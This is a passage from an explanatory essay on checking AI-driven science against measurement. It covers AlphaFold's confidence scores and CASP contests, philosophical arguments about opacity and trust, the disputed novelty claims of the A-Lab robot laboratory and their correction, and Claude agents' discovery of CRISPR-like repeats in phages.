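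This calculation needs a measured structure, which most proteins lack. The proteins used in training had measured structures, so DeepMind could train the network to predict the score its own output would receive. For a new protein, AlphaFold therefore estimates the score its prediction would get if compared with a measured structure. Users generally treat a score above 90 as very reliable, and a score below 50 often marks a stretch of chain with no fixed shape.

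The EMBL-EBI database displays a malaria protein with a mean score of 85.57, but a prediction with that mean could still have one badly wrong loop. Because the score is local, it can also miss a wrong angle between two rigid halves of a protein that are each predicted correctly. AlphaFold estimates this kind of error separately with the predicted aligned error, which is the expected error in the position of one amino acid when the predicted and true structures are aligned on another.

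A system can make accurate predictions without being able to estimate how accurate they are. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, December 2026) tested how well general-purpose coding agents predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they could not. They were barely better than chance at choosing the best of several attempts at a protein, so a biologist given their predictions would have little idea which to measure first.

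### Blind contests

The main test of structure prediction is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest that predates AlphaFold. It has run every two years since 1994, and nobody can know the answers beforehand. According to CASP (2026), experimental laboratories told the organisers of the seventeenth round between spring and summer which structures they were about to solve. The organisers released the sequences, and teams submitted their models before the coordinates became public. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the part of the contest they judge, then compared the models with the measurements. Tests of AI systems usually go wrong because the answers were in the training data, which cannot have happened here because the answers were unpublished.

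According to CASP, which runs the prediction contests, predictors got the overall fold of most proteins right for the first time in 2018. In 2020, when AlphaFold2 won by a large margin, many predictions rivalled experiment in accuracy. Predictions for complexes of several proteins improved greatly in 2022, but the 2024 results suggested a plateau. In *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues report that the 2024 predictors, as a group, got the fold of every individual protein domain right. They still had trouble with truncated sequences, irregular stretches of chain, and proteins that change shape when another chain binds to them.

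Deep-learning predictions are less consistently accurate beyond single proteins. CASP called immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, "a major failure area" for deep learning. Predictions of how small molecules bind often fell short of experimental accuracy. For RNA and DNA, the new methods were usually no better than the old ones, and both did badly when nobody had measured a related structure. In response, the organisers chose categories for 2026 that concentrate on the kinds of case where they expect errors.

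The results of the international protein structure prediction competition came out at the end of November 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes several first places for a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, in categories including single proteins and immune complexes. The team ran several prediction engines in parallel and selected among their outputs. First place shows that a method did better than its rivals, but not that predictions of immune complexes have become good enough to use without measurement.

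Contests also influence what people count as success. Hocquet, Wieber and Carrier (2025), in *And the winner is…Alphafold!*, connect AlphaFold's Nobel Prize with a way of doing science based on winning contests. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, points out that the phrase applies to a particular benchmark. Many proteins change shape as they work, and Moult counts these changes among the remaining problems.

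CASP also depends on money and the goodwill of laboratories. RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* notes that the contest's tighter focus on difficult cases makes good targets harder to obtain. In July 2025, according to a STAT news story that boboviz (2025) relayed on an online forum, Google DeepMind agreed to a one-time gift that would support CASP for about a year. John Jumper, who co-created AlphaFold2, is on CASP's advisory board. Neither the gift nor Jumper's role casts doubt on the results, since the assessors work separately and anyone can download the models and recalculate the scores. Still, it would be better if the best test of a company's system did not need funding from that company.

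### Single predictions against experiment

A contest covers a few hundred targets at most, but researchers can compare AlphaFold with any measured structure. In a 2024 study that Mo cites, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold2 predictions with 102 crystallographic maps, which they had computed without using the published models. Many predictions matched the maps remarkably well. But on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the predictions averaged 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the published structures. The median prediction differed from the published structure by 1.0 ångström, while structures of the same protein in two different crystals typically differed by 0.6. Some very high-confidence predictions had the wrong angle between two parts of the protein or the wrong path for the chain. The team recommended treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses".

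These results don't apply directly to AlphaFold3, but a similar pattern has appeared there. Mo also cites a 2025 analysis by He and colleagues of 74 structures of G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), a family of cell-membrane proteins that about a third of approved drugs act on. AlphaFold3 got the overall architecture of the receptors right, but its placement of ligands, the molecules that bind to them, was highly variable and often inaccurate. A chemist designing a drug cares mostly about the ligand, so an accurate receptor structure is not much help if the ligand is a few ångströms off or faces the wrong way.

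The difference probably comes from the data. Evolution has produced many variants of each receptor, and AlphaFold can use the clues in their sequences, but a newly synthesised drug has no evolutionary relatives.

Measurements can also improve the confidence scores. AlphaFold scores how well two proteins fit together, but a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance of being right. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, convert the scores to probabilities with isotonic regression. This method orders predictions by score, checks how many at each level agreed with measurement, and fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. A score of 0.7 might then become a 55 per cent chance that the predicted contact surface exceeds a chosen standard of quality. These probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 55 in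 100 such predictions do exceed it. This should hold for proteins like those used to fit the curve, but people need new measurements to find out whether it holds for others.

A measured structure is partly a model, which raises the same worry about independence as the weather analyses did. X-ray detectors lose some of the information needed to compute a map, and crystallographers now often fill the gap with an AlphaFold prediction. A wrong prediction can then bias the map towards the predicted structure. To guard against this, crystallographers have long set aside about 5 per cent of the X-ray readings, kept them out of the fitting, and checked afterwards whether the finished model predicts them. The readings do not depend on AlphaFold, even when the model started from its prediction, so the criterion's second condition holds as long as laboratories keep and publish them.

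### Eleven thousand years of measurement

The PDB released 17,589 new structures in 2025, according to RCSB PDB. AlphaFold's best-known release contained about 200 million predictions. At the 2025 rate, measuring each of them would take

200,000,000 / 17,589 ≈ 11,400 years.

For the 260 million in the database now, the figure is about 14,800 years. Both figures are too low, because many new PDB entries show a protein that somebody had already measured, perhaps with a different drug attached. The backlog is also growing. In May 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reported another huge atlas of predictions, from a tool called ESMFold2.

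People can estimate how often AlphaFold is wrong by measuring a sample of proteins, though AlphaFold would fail the criterion if it required someone to check every prediction. Suppose 10 per cent of the predictions are wrong by some agreed standard, and laboratories measure 1,000 proteins chosen at random. The standard error of their estimate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or just under 1 percentage point, so the estimate will usually be within 2 points of the true rate. The formula does not include the size of the database, so 1,000 measurements would give as precise an estimate for 200 billion predictions as for 200 million.

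As with the 250 checks in the invented field, the sample would not show which predictions are wrong, but the confidence scores help to identify them. With invented numbers, suppose 120 million predictions have high scores and 2 per cent of those are wrong, while 80 million have low scores and 40 per cent are wrong. Overall about 17 per cent are wrong, but a biologist who uses only high-scoring predictions faces a 2 per cent risk of error with each one. Measuring a sample from each group is enough to establish both rates. Laboratories can then reserve their measurements for low-scoring proteins and for cases where an error would be expensive. Real scores can offer this benefit, because CASP considers modellers' estimates of the accuracy of their own protein structures consistently reliable.

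Laboratories measure proteins that interest them and are rigid enough to measure, rather than a random sample, so flexible proteins and those from little-studied microbes are underrepresented in the PDB. An error rate calculated from the PDB may be too low for these proteins.

A search of the database for something rare can return mostly errors, even when AlphaFold is seldom wrong. Suppose a team looks through 200 million predictions for an unusual shape that 1 protein in 100,000 really has, and that AlphaFold wrongly gives this shape to 1 in 10,000. The search will return 2,000 real examples and about 20,000 false ones. About nine in ten hits will be errors, although AlphaFold was right about the shape in 99.99 per cent of cases. The team should measure some of the hits, because a random sample of the whole database would include very few of them.

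The scores also apply only to the structure AlphaFold predicts. A protein that scores high when predicted on its own may still take a different shape when a drug binds to it.

According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, most scientists accept AlphaFold's structures without checking them, and their later experiments test something else. In a project that Ren and colleagues published in 2023, AlphaFold predicted the structure of a protein linked to liver cancer, and other AI tools designed molecules to bind to it. The team made seven of the molecules, and one bound to the protein, which is some evidence that the structure was right. If all seven had failed, the team would not have known whether the structure, the design software or the chemistry was at fault. Later experiments like these can expose a bad prediction, but they are slower and more ambiguous than measuring the protein's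 structure directly.

When someone does measure a protein's structure, the result goes into the Protein Data Bank, where developers can use it to train later models. The measurement directly corrects the prediction for that one protein, but it does less to correct papers that already relied on the old prediction.

### What makes a system opaque

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that matters for judging its result. The process is essentially opaque to that person if, given human limits, they could never know all of this. Boge and Paul Grünke add a third level, fundamental opacity, for a process that nobody could know completely.

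AlphaFold has been opaque in more than one of these ways. A biologist who has never studied neural networks could remedy some of this opacity by taking a course. DeepMind caused another kind by restricting access to AlphaFold3. *Scientific slop*, an article on generative AI in genomics, recounts that the company released the code only after pressure from scientists. The remaining opacity is harder to remove because, although anyone can read the millions of numbers inside AlphaFold2, no one can restate them as reasons why a particular protein chain should bend to the left.

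### Koskinen's argument from trust

Scientists relied on results they did not understand long before neural networks. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that this is unavoidable in modern research, because no member of a large team can vouch for all of its evidence. Each member accepts results that colleagues produced with skills he or she lacks. Hardwig called the trustworthiness of those colleagues "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

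Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, builds on this idea. Her argument has four steps.

1. Scientists depend on work that they cannot check themselves, and this is acceptable only if they have good grounds to trust the people who did it.
2. Trust differs from reliance. A colleague who fakes data betrays you, whereas a rope that snaps only disappoints you. Trust therefore makes sense only towards someone who can take responsibility.
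3. Instruments fit this picture because somebody understands them and can answer for them. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers.
4. Nobody fully understands an essentially opaque AI system, so nobody can answer for it in this informed way, and the chain of trust breaks.

Koskinen concludes that the leading account of why scientists may depend on one another cannot explain why they may depend on such systems. She does not conclude that scientists should give the systems up. The usual response, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek call computational reliabilism, is that testing and a history of success can justify reliance on an opaque process. Koskinen thinks this describes current practice well but leaves out responsibility.

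One of Koskinen's own examples suggests that people can correct an AI system's errors without the understanding she asks for. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, psychedelic-looking patch that makes image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. It is not entirely clear why the patch works, but people found the weakness from outside the classifier, and Koskinen notes that developers can now take it into account.

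Her argument is stronger where no measurement can settle the matter. Some classifiers sort cases by a standard that is partly a value judgment, such as how much abnormality in a scan should count as disease. If nobody can say what standard a network applies, critics may not know what to object to. Predicting protein shapes depends much less on value judgments.

### Peters on responsibility

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, disputes the fourth step. He says that taking responsibility for a system might mean knowing everything relevant about how it works inside, or it might mean being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Koskinen's argument depends on the first meaning, which Peters thinks is too strong. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old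 does, even though they don't understand the child's brain. Researchers' minds are also opaque, even to themselves, so if responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for their own conclusions.

In her reply, Koskinen accepts that developers can be morally or legally responsible for a system they do not understand, but denies that this gives them the informed responsibility that science needs. That seems a fair answer to the example of the child, since being liable for a broken window is different from being able to vouch for a measurement. On the opacity of minds, she replies that a scientist can still publicly provide what others need to evaluate a conclusion, including the criteria behind each classification.

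Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, compares the explanations given by human experts with those given by software. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to the plaques on the scan, describe her training and cite her record of accuracy, but none of this reveals what happened in her brain. Software that explains AI outputs can offer similar information. For instance, it can highlight the part of an image that influenced the result, and developers can test that explanation by masking the part and checking whether performance drops. Peters admits that such explanations may be unfaithful, and says that trust should come in degrees. He says he is not claiming that reliability alone is enough. He also wants explanations that are faithful enough for the purpose, and continued monitoring by developers.

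The criterion requires less than Peters does. A crystallographer can find out whether a predicted helix is in the wrong place without knowing which inputs influenced it. Some knowledge of the design is still useful, because biologists who know that AlphaFold2 uses related sequences have reason to suspect its predictions for proteins with few known relatives. CASP made such proteins a priority in 2026.

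Continued monitoring by the developers is a weaker reason to rely on AlphaFold than the contest results and measured structures. Randolph reports that Google DeepMind dissolved the AlphaFold team in 2026 and that Jumper was leaving for Anthropic, though the database and prediction server remain available. If scientists relied on AlphaFold mainly because its makers controlled it, they had less reason to do so once the team broke up. The breakup did not weaken the evidence from the contests and measured structures.

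### Discovery and justification

Peters also draws on Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification, under which an idea's opaque origin does no harm if the idea must then be justified by evidence. The arthritis drug baricitinib is an example. Richardson's team used the BenevolentAI system to identify it as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and Durán (2025) asks what justified their belief in the output. The later RECOVERY trial in Britain made it possible to accept the drug without trusting the system. In that trial, 12 per cent of the patients assigned to the drug died within 28 days, compared with 14 per cent of those who received the usual care.

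The same AlphaFold prediction can be part of discovery or serve as evidence, depending on how a laboratory uses it. If a laboratory uses a predicted structure to decide what to measure, the prediction belongs to discovery. If another laboratory designs drugs around that structure without measuring it, the prediction serves as evidence, and the laboratory needs some reason to believe it. A journal editor who wants to apply this distinction therefore has to ask what the authors did with the prediction.

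### Reliability as a sufficient ground

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. He argues that relying on an opaque system requires the system to be reliable but does not require trust in anyone who understands it. Trustworthy researchers must have compellingly established that reliability empirically for the context in question.

Science still relies on trust here, but in the people who test the network rather than people who understand it. CASP's assessors can explain exactly how they scored a model, and others can repeat the calculation. If the assessors cheated, they would be betraying trust in Koskinen's sense. Koskinen could still object that no person answers for the network's inner workings. For protein shapes, it is hard to see what such a person would add, since measurements could show that their assurances were wrong, just as they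 can for the assessors' verdict.

Ortmann's position is the closest in this dispute to correctability without understanding. The qualifier "for a given context" is important because AlphaFold3 seems reliable for the overall shape of a GPCR but unreliable for the position of a drug inside it, and both predictions come in the same file. Even a user who knows how reliable AlphaFold3 is in a given context knows only how likely a prediction is to be right, and somebody has to measure the particular protein to correct it.

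### Whether the grounds are new

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but argues that none of the familiar justifications fits. The most obvious is a good track record, which developers usually assess by testing a model on cases held back from the same collection as the training data. Many networks can do equally well on such a test but behave differently in use, and because the networks are opaque, nobody can tell by inspecting them which will fail. Unusual cases are also common in much real-world data, so even a large test may miss important ones.

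Duede also argues that scientists cannot treat a network as they treat an instrument. A thermometer works through a physical process that people understand, and a conventional simulation carries out a procedure based on theory. Nor is a network like an expert, because scientists relate differently to a colleague's reasoning than to a network's calculations. Duede concludes that relying on a network requires a new kind of justification.

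The weather experiment in which researchers removed the strong storms from the training data supports Duede's point about track records, because models with nearly equal everyday scores gave very different forecasts for the most severe cyclones. CASP is a better test than the ones he criticises, since its targets are new proteins and the organisers look for difficult kinds, but it covers only proteins that some laboratory managed to measure.

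Whether the justification is philosophically new may not matter much for the criterion. If Duede is right, AlphaFold's record of success, however many contests it includes, is a poor guide to how well it will predict unfamiliar kinds of protein, so people have to keep measuring structures in the laboratory as its uses spread.

*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* examines whether an unmeasured prediction can count as scientific knowledge. It presents three claims that cannot all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge; an untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from known principles; and scientific knowledge cannot be completely opaque to every human being. The paper rejects the third, arguing that science as a social institution can know a protein's shape through principles that no individual has access to.

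It would be simpler to give up the first claim for untested predictions. The paper gives a reason when it notes that someone who knows the odds in a lottery does not know that a particular ticket will lose. Similarly, a high AlphaFold score is not enough for us to know that a particular structure is correct. Terwilliger's team recommended treating such predictions as hypotheses. A laboratory can reasonably build on a hypothesis for years, provided its papers identify the structure as a prediction and report the score, so that whoever later measures the protein can tell which conclusions have to change.

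## A robot laboratory's claims re-examined by outside chemists

People make the measurements that test AlphaFold's predictions, but at the A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, machines make both the predictions and the measurements. Software chooses a recipe, robots make the compound and measure it with X-rays, and other software decides whether the measurement confirms the prediction. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Other chemists examined the published X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

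### How the A-Lab makes a compound

The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a public database of crystal structures calculated from quantum mechanics. It looked for compounds that were stable or nearly stable according to the calculations, but missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large archive of known structures. It dropped those containing radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, and any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a text-mined collection of more than 24,000 papers. This left 432 candidates. The calculations suggested that 146 would survive in air, and the team chose its targets from these based on which raw materials it could easily get.

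One program, trained on published recipes, proposes up to five sets of starting powders for each target by analogy with similar compounds, and another proposes a heating temperature. Robots weigh the powders, mix them with ethanol and small ceramic balls, dry the slurry, heat it for four hours, grind the product and scan it with X-rays for eight minutes. If the target makes up less than half of the product, a third program plans another attempt, using a record of which substances have reacted with each other.

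This search sometimes worked well. According to the supplement to the corrected paper, the first recipes for a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, mostly gave glass. At a lower temperature they gave two simpler phosphates that had little tendency to react further. The program then tried other starting powders. One set reacted by a different route, and the final product was 75 per cent CaFe₂P₂O₉.

### How X-rays identify a powder

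Atoms in a crystal lie in regular layers. X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles, which Bragg's law gives:

λ = 2*d* sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the ray and the layers. Chemists plot the intensity against 2θ, and each set of layers can produce a peak. With the copper X-rays that laboratories commonly use (λ = 1.54 ångströms), a peak at 2θ = 18.4° comes from layers about 4.8 ångströms apart, since 1.54 / (2 sin 9.2°) ≈ 4.8.

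The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms are at which positions within it. Elements with similar numbers of electrons, such as tin and antimony, are hard to tell apart with X-rays. If the powder is a mixture, the patterns of all its ingredients overlap.

To identify a powder, chemists propose a structure or a mixture, calculate its diffraction pattern, and adjust the details until the calculated and measured patterns match as closely as possible, a process called Rietveld refinement. They then examine any remaining differences. A measured peak absent from the calculated pattern means that something in the proposal is missing or wrong.

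The A-Lab automates this work. A neural network trained on simulated patterns identifies the substances probably in the powder, and a second program does the refinement. The team trained the second program on only eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃, and rewarded it for reducing a single measure of total misfit. In a test on three mixtures of two other compounds, the program got the proportions about right.

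### Two readings of one pattern

One of the reported successes was Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, an oxide of magnesium, manganese and nickel. The predicted structure is ordered, meaning that magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate, fixed positions. But in 1995 Taguchi and colleagues had reported a disordered compound with the same composition, in which magnesium and nickel are scattered at random over the same positions. The two calculated patterns differ mainly in the height of the peak at 18.4°, which should be 59 per cent of the height of the strongest peak if the atoms are ordered and 33 per cent if they are disordered.

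In its published analysis, the A-Lab team fitted the ordered structure to the pattern and counted a success. Leeman, Liu and colleagues, seven chemists at Princeton and University College London, interpreted the same pattern differently in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). The ordered structure gave a peak at 18.4° that was much too intense, which suggested that the atoms were not ordered. It also left a peak just above 30° almost completely unexplained. The 1995 compound has no peak there, but a known oxide of nickel and manganese does. The chemists thought the powder was probably a mixture of known substances, including the 1995 compound and this oxide.

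Such a mistake can be hard to see in the total misfit. A missing peak may rule out the whole proposal, yet add no more to the misfit than slightly wrong shapes for the other peaks. Similarly, people saw the false rain in ECMWF's forecasts on a map, although it hardly affected the average scores.

### The four kinds of error

The A-Lab team classified 36 compounds as full successes, including two that needed people to regrind or reheat the samples. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36, and many had more than one.

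| Problem | Compounds affected (of 36) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data very badly | 18 | KMn₃O₆ |
| The fit uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
| The compound itself is already known | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

The most common problem arose before the robots mixed anything: compounds that chemists had already made in disordered form looked new. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, because the usual quantum calculations require a whole atom at every position and cannot easily handle a position that is, say, half magnesium and half nickel. The literature searches probably missed some of the disordered versions because chemists write their formulas differently. For example, a search for Mg₃MnNi₃O₈ would not find Taguchi's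 paper, which covers the series (Ni₁₋ₓMgₓ)₆MnO₈.

Besides the 36, the team had reported seven partial successes, in which the target was less than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues found significant problems with 42 of the 43 compounds. The exception was CaFe₂P₂O₉, for which the A-Lab's program had found the better recipe. Even this compound was not new. Mineralogists described it in 2023 as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, in a paper that came out after the A-Lab team had submitted its own. Leeman and colleagues accepted that two more compounds, both already in the literature, had probably been made, which gave a success rate of 3 in 58, or 5 per cent.

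Leeman and colleagues praised the robots and the choice of recipes, and said it might still be possible to make the predicted ordered compounds by other routes. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told Chemistry World (2024) the approach deserved publication at a high level, but that for now a knowledgeable person had to work out what the robots had made.

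### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported that he offered new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients, and accepted that a person could do a better refinement. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a fair defence of the robots, but it does not support the claim that the compounds were new, because whether they were new does not depend on who does the analysis.

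*Nature* published the team's *Author Correction* (2026) more than two years after the paper. The team had re-analysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked the new analysis. The *Author Correction* removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 reported successes, and called the other four inconclusive. It also changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials". Szymanski and colleagues wrote that their claims of novelty had been "subject to misinterpretation", since they had meant that the compounds were new to the platform, not necessarily new to science.

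That explanation is hard to reconcile with the original paper, where the team wrote in a single sentence both that all the targets were new to the laboratory and that, to the best of its knowledge, 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports. The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related composition for 44 of 57 targets. These include 38 of the 42 compounds that the laboratory made or may have made, with or without human help, but only 6 of the 15 that it failed to make. The A-Lab therefore seems to have done best with targets similar to compounds that chemists had already made.

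The critics were right about novelty. The two groups' counts of successful syntheses, 36 of 57 and 3 of 58, still differ widely, largely because they define success differently. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partially disordered version of the target.

Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that needed human help, is a clear example. The predicted ordered structure would give a peak near 21.1°, and the measured pattern has none. The size of the repeating unit also fits a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. It is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in pure nickel oxide, and in mixtures it changes almost in proportion to the share of nickel. The team's structure file gives 4.2031, so the share of nickel is

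(4.214 − 4.2031) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26,

which is very close to the quarter that the formula requires. The powder therefore has the right composition and the wrong arrangement. By the A-Lab team's rule this is a success. Leeman and colleagues call it a failure to make the predicted compound, and the corrected supplement cites a 1992 report of the same mixture.

The team's rule follows common practice, since calculations of this kind rarely include disorder. But the stricter rule is more useful to a chemist deciding whether to trust the database, because the calculation was for the ordered compound, and order can affect a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

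### What the correction depended on

In this case, machines both made and interpreted the measurement, but the criterion's second condition still held. The software's predictions did not affect where the X-ray instrument recorded peaks, so people could set aside the software's interpretation and work from the pattern itself.

Leeman and colleagues could re-examine the claims because the A-Lab team had published a pattern for every reported success, although only as pictures. They used a program to convert the graphs into numbers. It had trouble picking out the green dots that marked the measurements, so they recovered the measurements by adding the fitted curve to the curve showing the differences between measurement and fit. The result was less precise than the original data, but good enough for new refinements in the same software the A-Lab uses.

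The critics also relied on decades of measurements by other people. Five of the claimed compounds contained lead and antimony and were related to the pigment Naples yellow. Cascales and colleagues had described disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986. Someone without that background could have looked at the same graphs and seen nothing wrong, as *Nature*'s reviewers apparently did before they approved the paper in October 2023.

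Robert Palgrave of University College London raised the problems on X within days of publication and also wrote to *Nature*. Leslie Schoop of Princeton saw the posts and suggested a fuller analysis. They and their colleagues posted a preprint of their critique on 8 January 2024, 40 days after the A-Lab paper appeared, and *PRX Energy* published the final version on 7 March, 99 days after the paper. The formal correction took more than two years, nearly as long as the average delay before a retraction. Specialists who followed the dispute could stop relying on the claim almost at once, while anyone who read only *Nature* had to wait for the correction.

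News coverage took up the critique early, but some databases still carry the uncorrected claim. 404 Media's *Google says it discovered millions of new materials with AI* reported the critique together with doubts about Google DeepMind's own predicted crystals, and Helix (2026), a magazine at Northwestern University, mentions the objections straight after the claim. The corrected paper's abstract gives the result as 36 of 57, but on PubMed Central the one-line summary beneath it still reads "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets". The University of Minnesota's record of the paper by Szymanski and colleagues has the old title and abstract. A program that collects facts from summaries and abstracts could easily pick up the withdrawn claim.

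### Changes in later systems

The clearest response has been new software for analysing the patterns. In 2025 Yuxing Fei, Matthew McDermott and Ceder, who had all co-written the A-Lab paper, and other colleagues described a program called Dara. It searches for combinations of substances that could explain a pattern, refines each promising one, and reports several answers when more than one fits. A person or a measurement from another instrument can then determine which is correct. This meets much of the critics' demand that a laboratory rule out known materials before it announces a new one.

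Developers of prediction software have also begun to allow for disorder. Microsoft's MatterGen, a model that designs new crystals, appeared in *Nature* in January 2025 with a matching program that treats ordered and disordered versions of a compound as the same. Later that year, however, the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that TaCr₂O₆, which MatterGen's developers had synthesised as a demonstration, was a disordered oxide known since 1972 and already in the model's training data. If Juelsholt is right, the improved software still needed checking by someone who knew the older literature.

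There is less sign of change in response to the recommendations about laboratory practice. Leeman and colleagues asked for measurements of a product's chemical composition as well as its structure, and suggested growing small single crystals, which give much less ambiguous X-ray data than powders. The corrected A-Lab paper likewise states that future laboratories would benefit from electron microscopy and mass spectrometry. These techniques would require more equipment and slow a process whose main attraction is speed.

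### Whether correction comes too late

A critic could say that 99 days, the time seven chemists took to prepare and publish their analysis of 43 compounds, is far too long when a laboratory never stops. At the rate in the original paper, the A-Lab would have reported about 240 more compounds in that time. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* put its capacity at up to 200 samples a day.

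The A-Lab averaged only about 4.5 samples a day over a year and a half (2,455 in total), according to the corrected supplement, compared with about 21 a day during the 17-day run. A false claim about a new oxide is also unlikely to hurt anyone before it is corrected. For many such claims, a few months' delay does little more than waste some experiments.

The objection is stronger for errors that stay inside the laboratory. The A-Lab records each reaction it observes and skips experiments whose results the record appears to settle, which can cut the number of possible experiments for a target by up to 80 per cent. The corrected supplement still lists one reaction as producing Ba₂ZrSnO₆ and another as producing KMn₃O₆. Leeman and colleagues interpret the first powder as a mixture of raw materials and known compounds, containing only 21 per cent of a disordered version of the target, and the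 second as probably one or more known potassium manganese oxides. If they are right, the A-Lab was planning experiments from mistaken entries long before anyone outside could see them. Correction after publication cannot prevent this, so someone must check the entries before the planning software uses them.

Such checks need not slow all of a laboratory's work. The A-Lab's errors were so common that a small sample would have exposed them. By the critics' count, only one of the 43 compounds was free of problems, so a specialist who checked the analysis of any two patterns before publication could have found at least one error. Rarer errors, such as those in AlphaFold's predictions, would need a larger sample. Leeman and colleagues point out that a robot laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people have to analyse every product. But a laboratory could reserve full analysis for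 a random sample and for any compound it plans to call new.

A laboratory should also keep its powders. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would distinguish the predicted compound from a known one lies at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans start at 10°, so re-analysing the published pattern cannot recover it. The A-Lab makes several grams of each product. If a laboratory stores some, anyone who later doubts the result can X-ray the powder again, starting the scan a few degrees lower.

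## A discovery announced for Claude and the question of who belongs to the community

At the A-Lab, robots ran the experiments and chemists elsewhere found the errors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried a different division of labour in biology, in which AI agents look for something worth studying and people do the experiments. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result on 23 September. About 950 Claude agents had searched a huge database of genetic sequences and picked out an unfamiliar arrangement of DNA in viruses, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

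The agents also reviewed one another's work before any person saw it. If an agent can be an investigator, the finding had already passed a round of criticism by investigators. Restricting the criterion to human investigators would exclude that review, and the restriction needs a justification.

### What the agents did

The arrangement occurs in jumbo phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and have unusually large genomes. It includes a gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. This gene sits beside a partner gene of unknown function and a row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 nucleotides (letters of genetic code) long. Anthropic calls the combination array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. Biologists had already catalogued the enzyme, but Anthropic thinks Claude was the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene.

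The repeats attracted attention because they resemble CRISPR, a bacterial antiviral defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. A CRISPR array stores short sequences, which the cell copies into RNA guides that direct an enzyme to particular stretches of DNA. In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports that ART arrays contain 3 to 21 copies of their repeat and lack the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR arrays.

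In the preprint behind the announcement, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they used language models. A conventional program sorts sequences by features that its designers list in advance, so it misses unusual features that nobody thought to list. Specialists can spot these by eye, but they cannot look through databases that double in size every four years. The team chose reverse transcriptases as a test case and asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for new systems built around these enzymes.

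One agent planned and did each task while a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. According to Constantin, they worked for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions without human input. They collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to read. One agent found ART during a side investigation. While looking through the sequence next to an odd enzyme gene, it noted that repeats were visible "by eye". It counted them, checked known systems and published papers for anything similar, and then reported the find.

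People did more than the word "autonomous" in the preprint's title suggests. They chose the family of enzymes, wrote the brief, set up the software in which the agents ran and reviewed the results. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes the biologist Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who said that such systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". The preprint's six authors all work at Anthropic, and Finkelstein pointed out that four of them are senior molecular biologists.

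### What people measured

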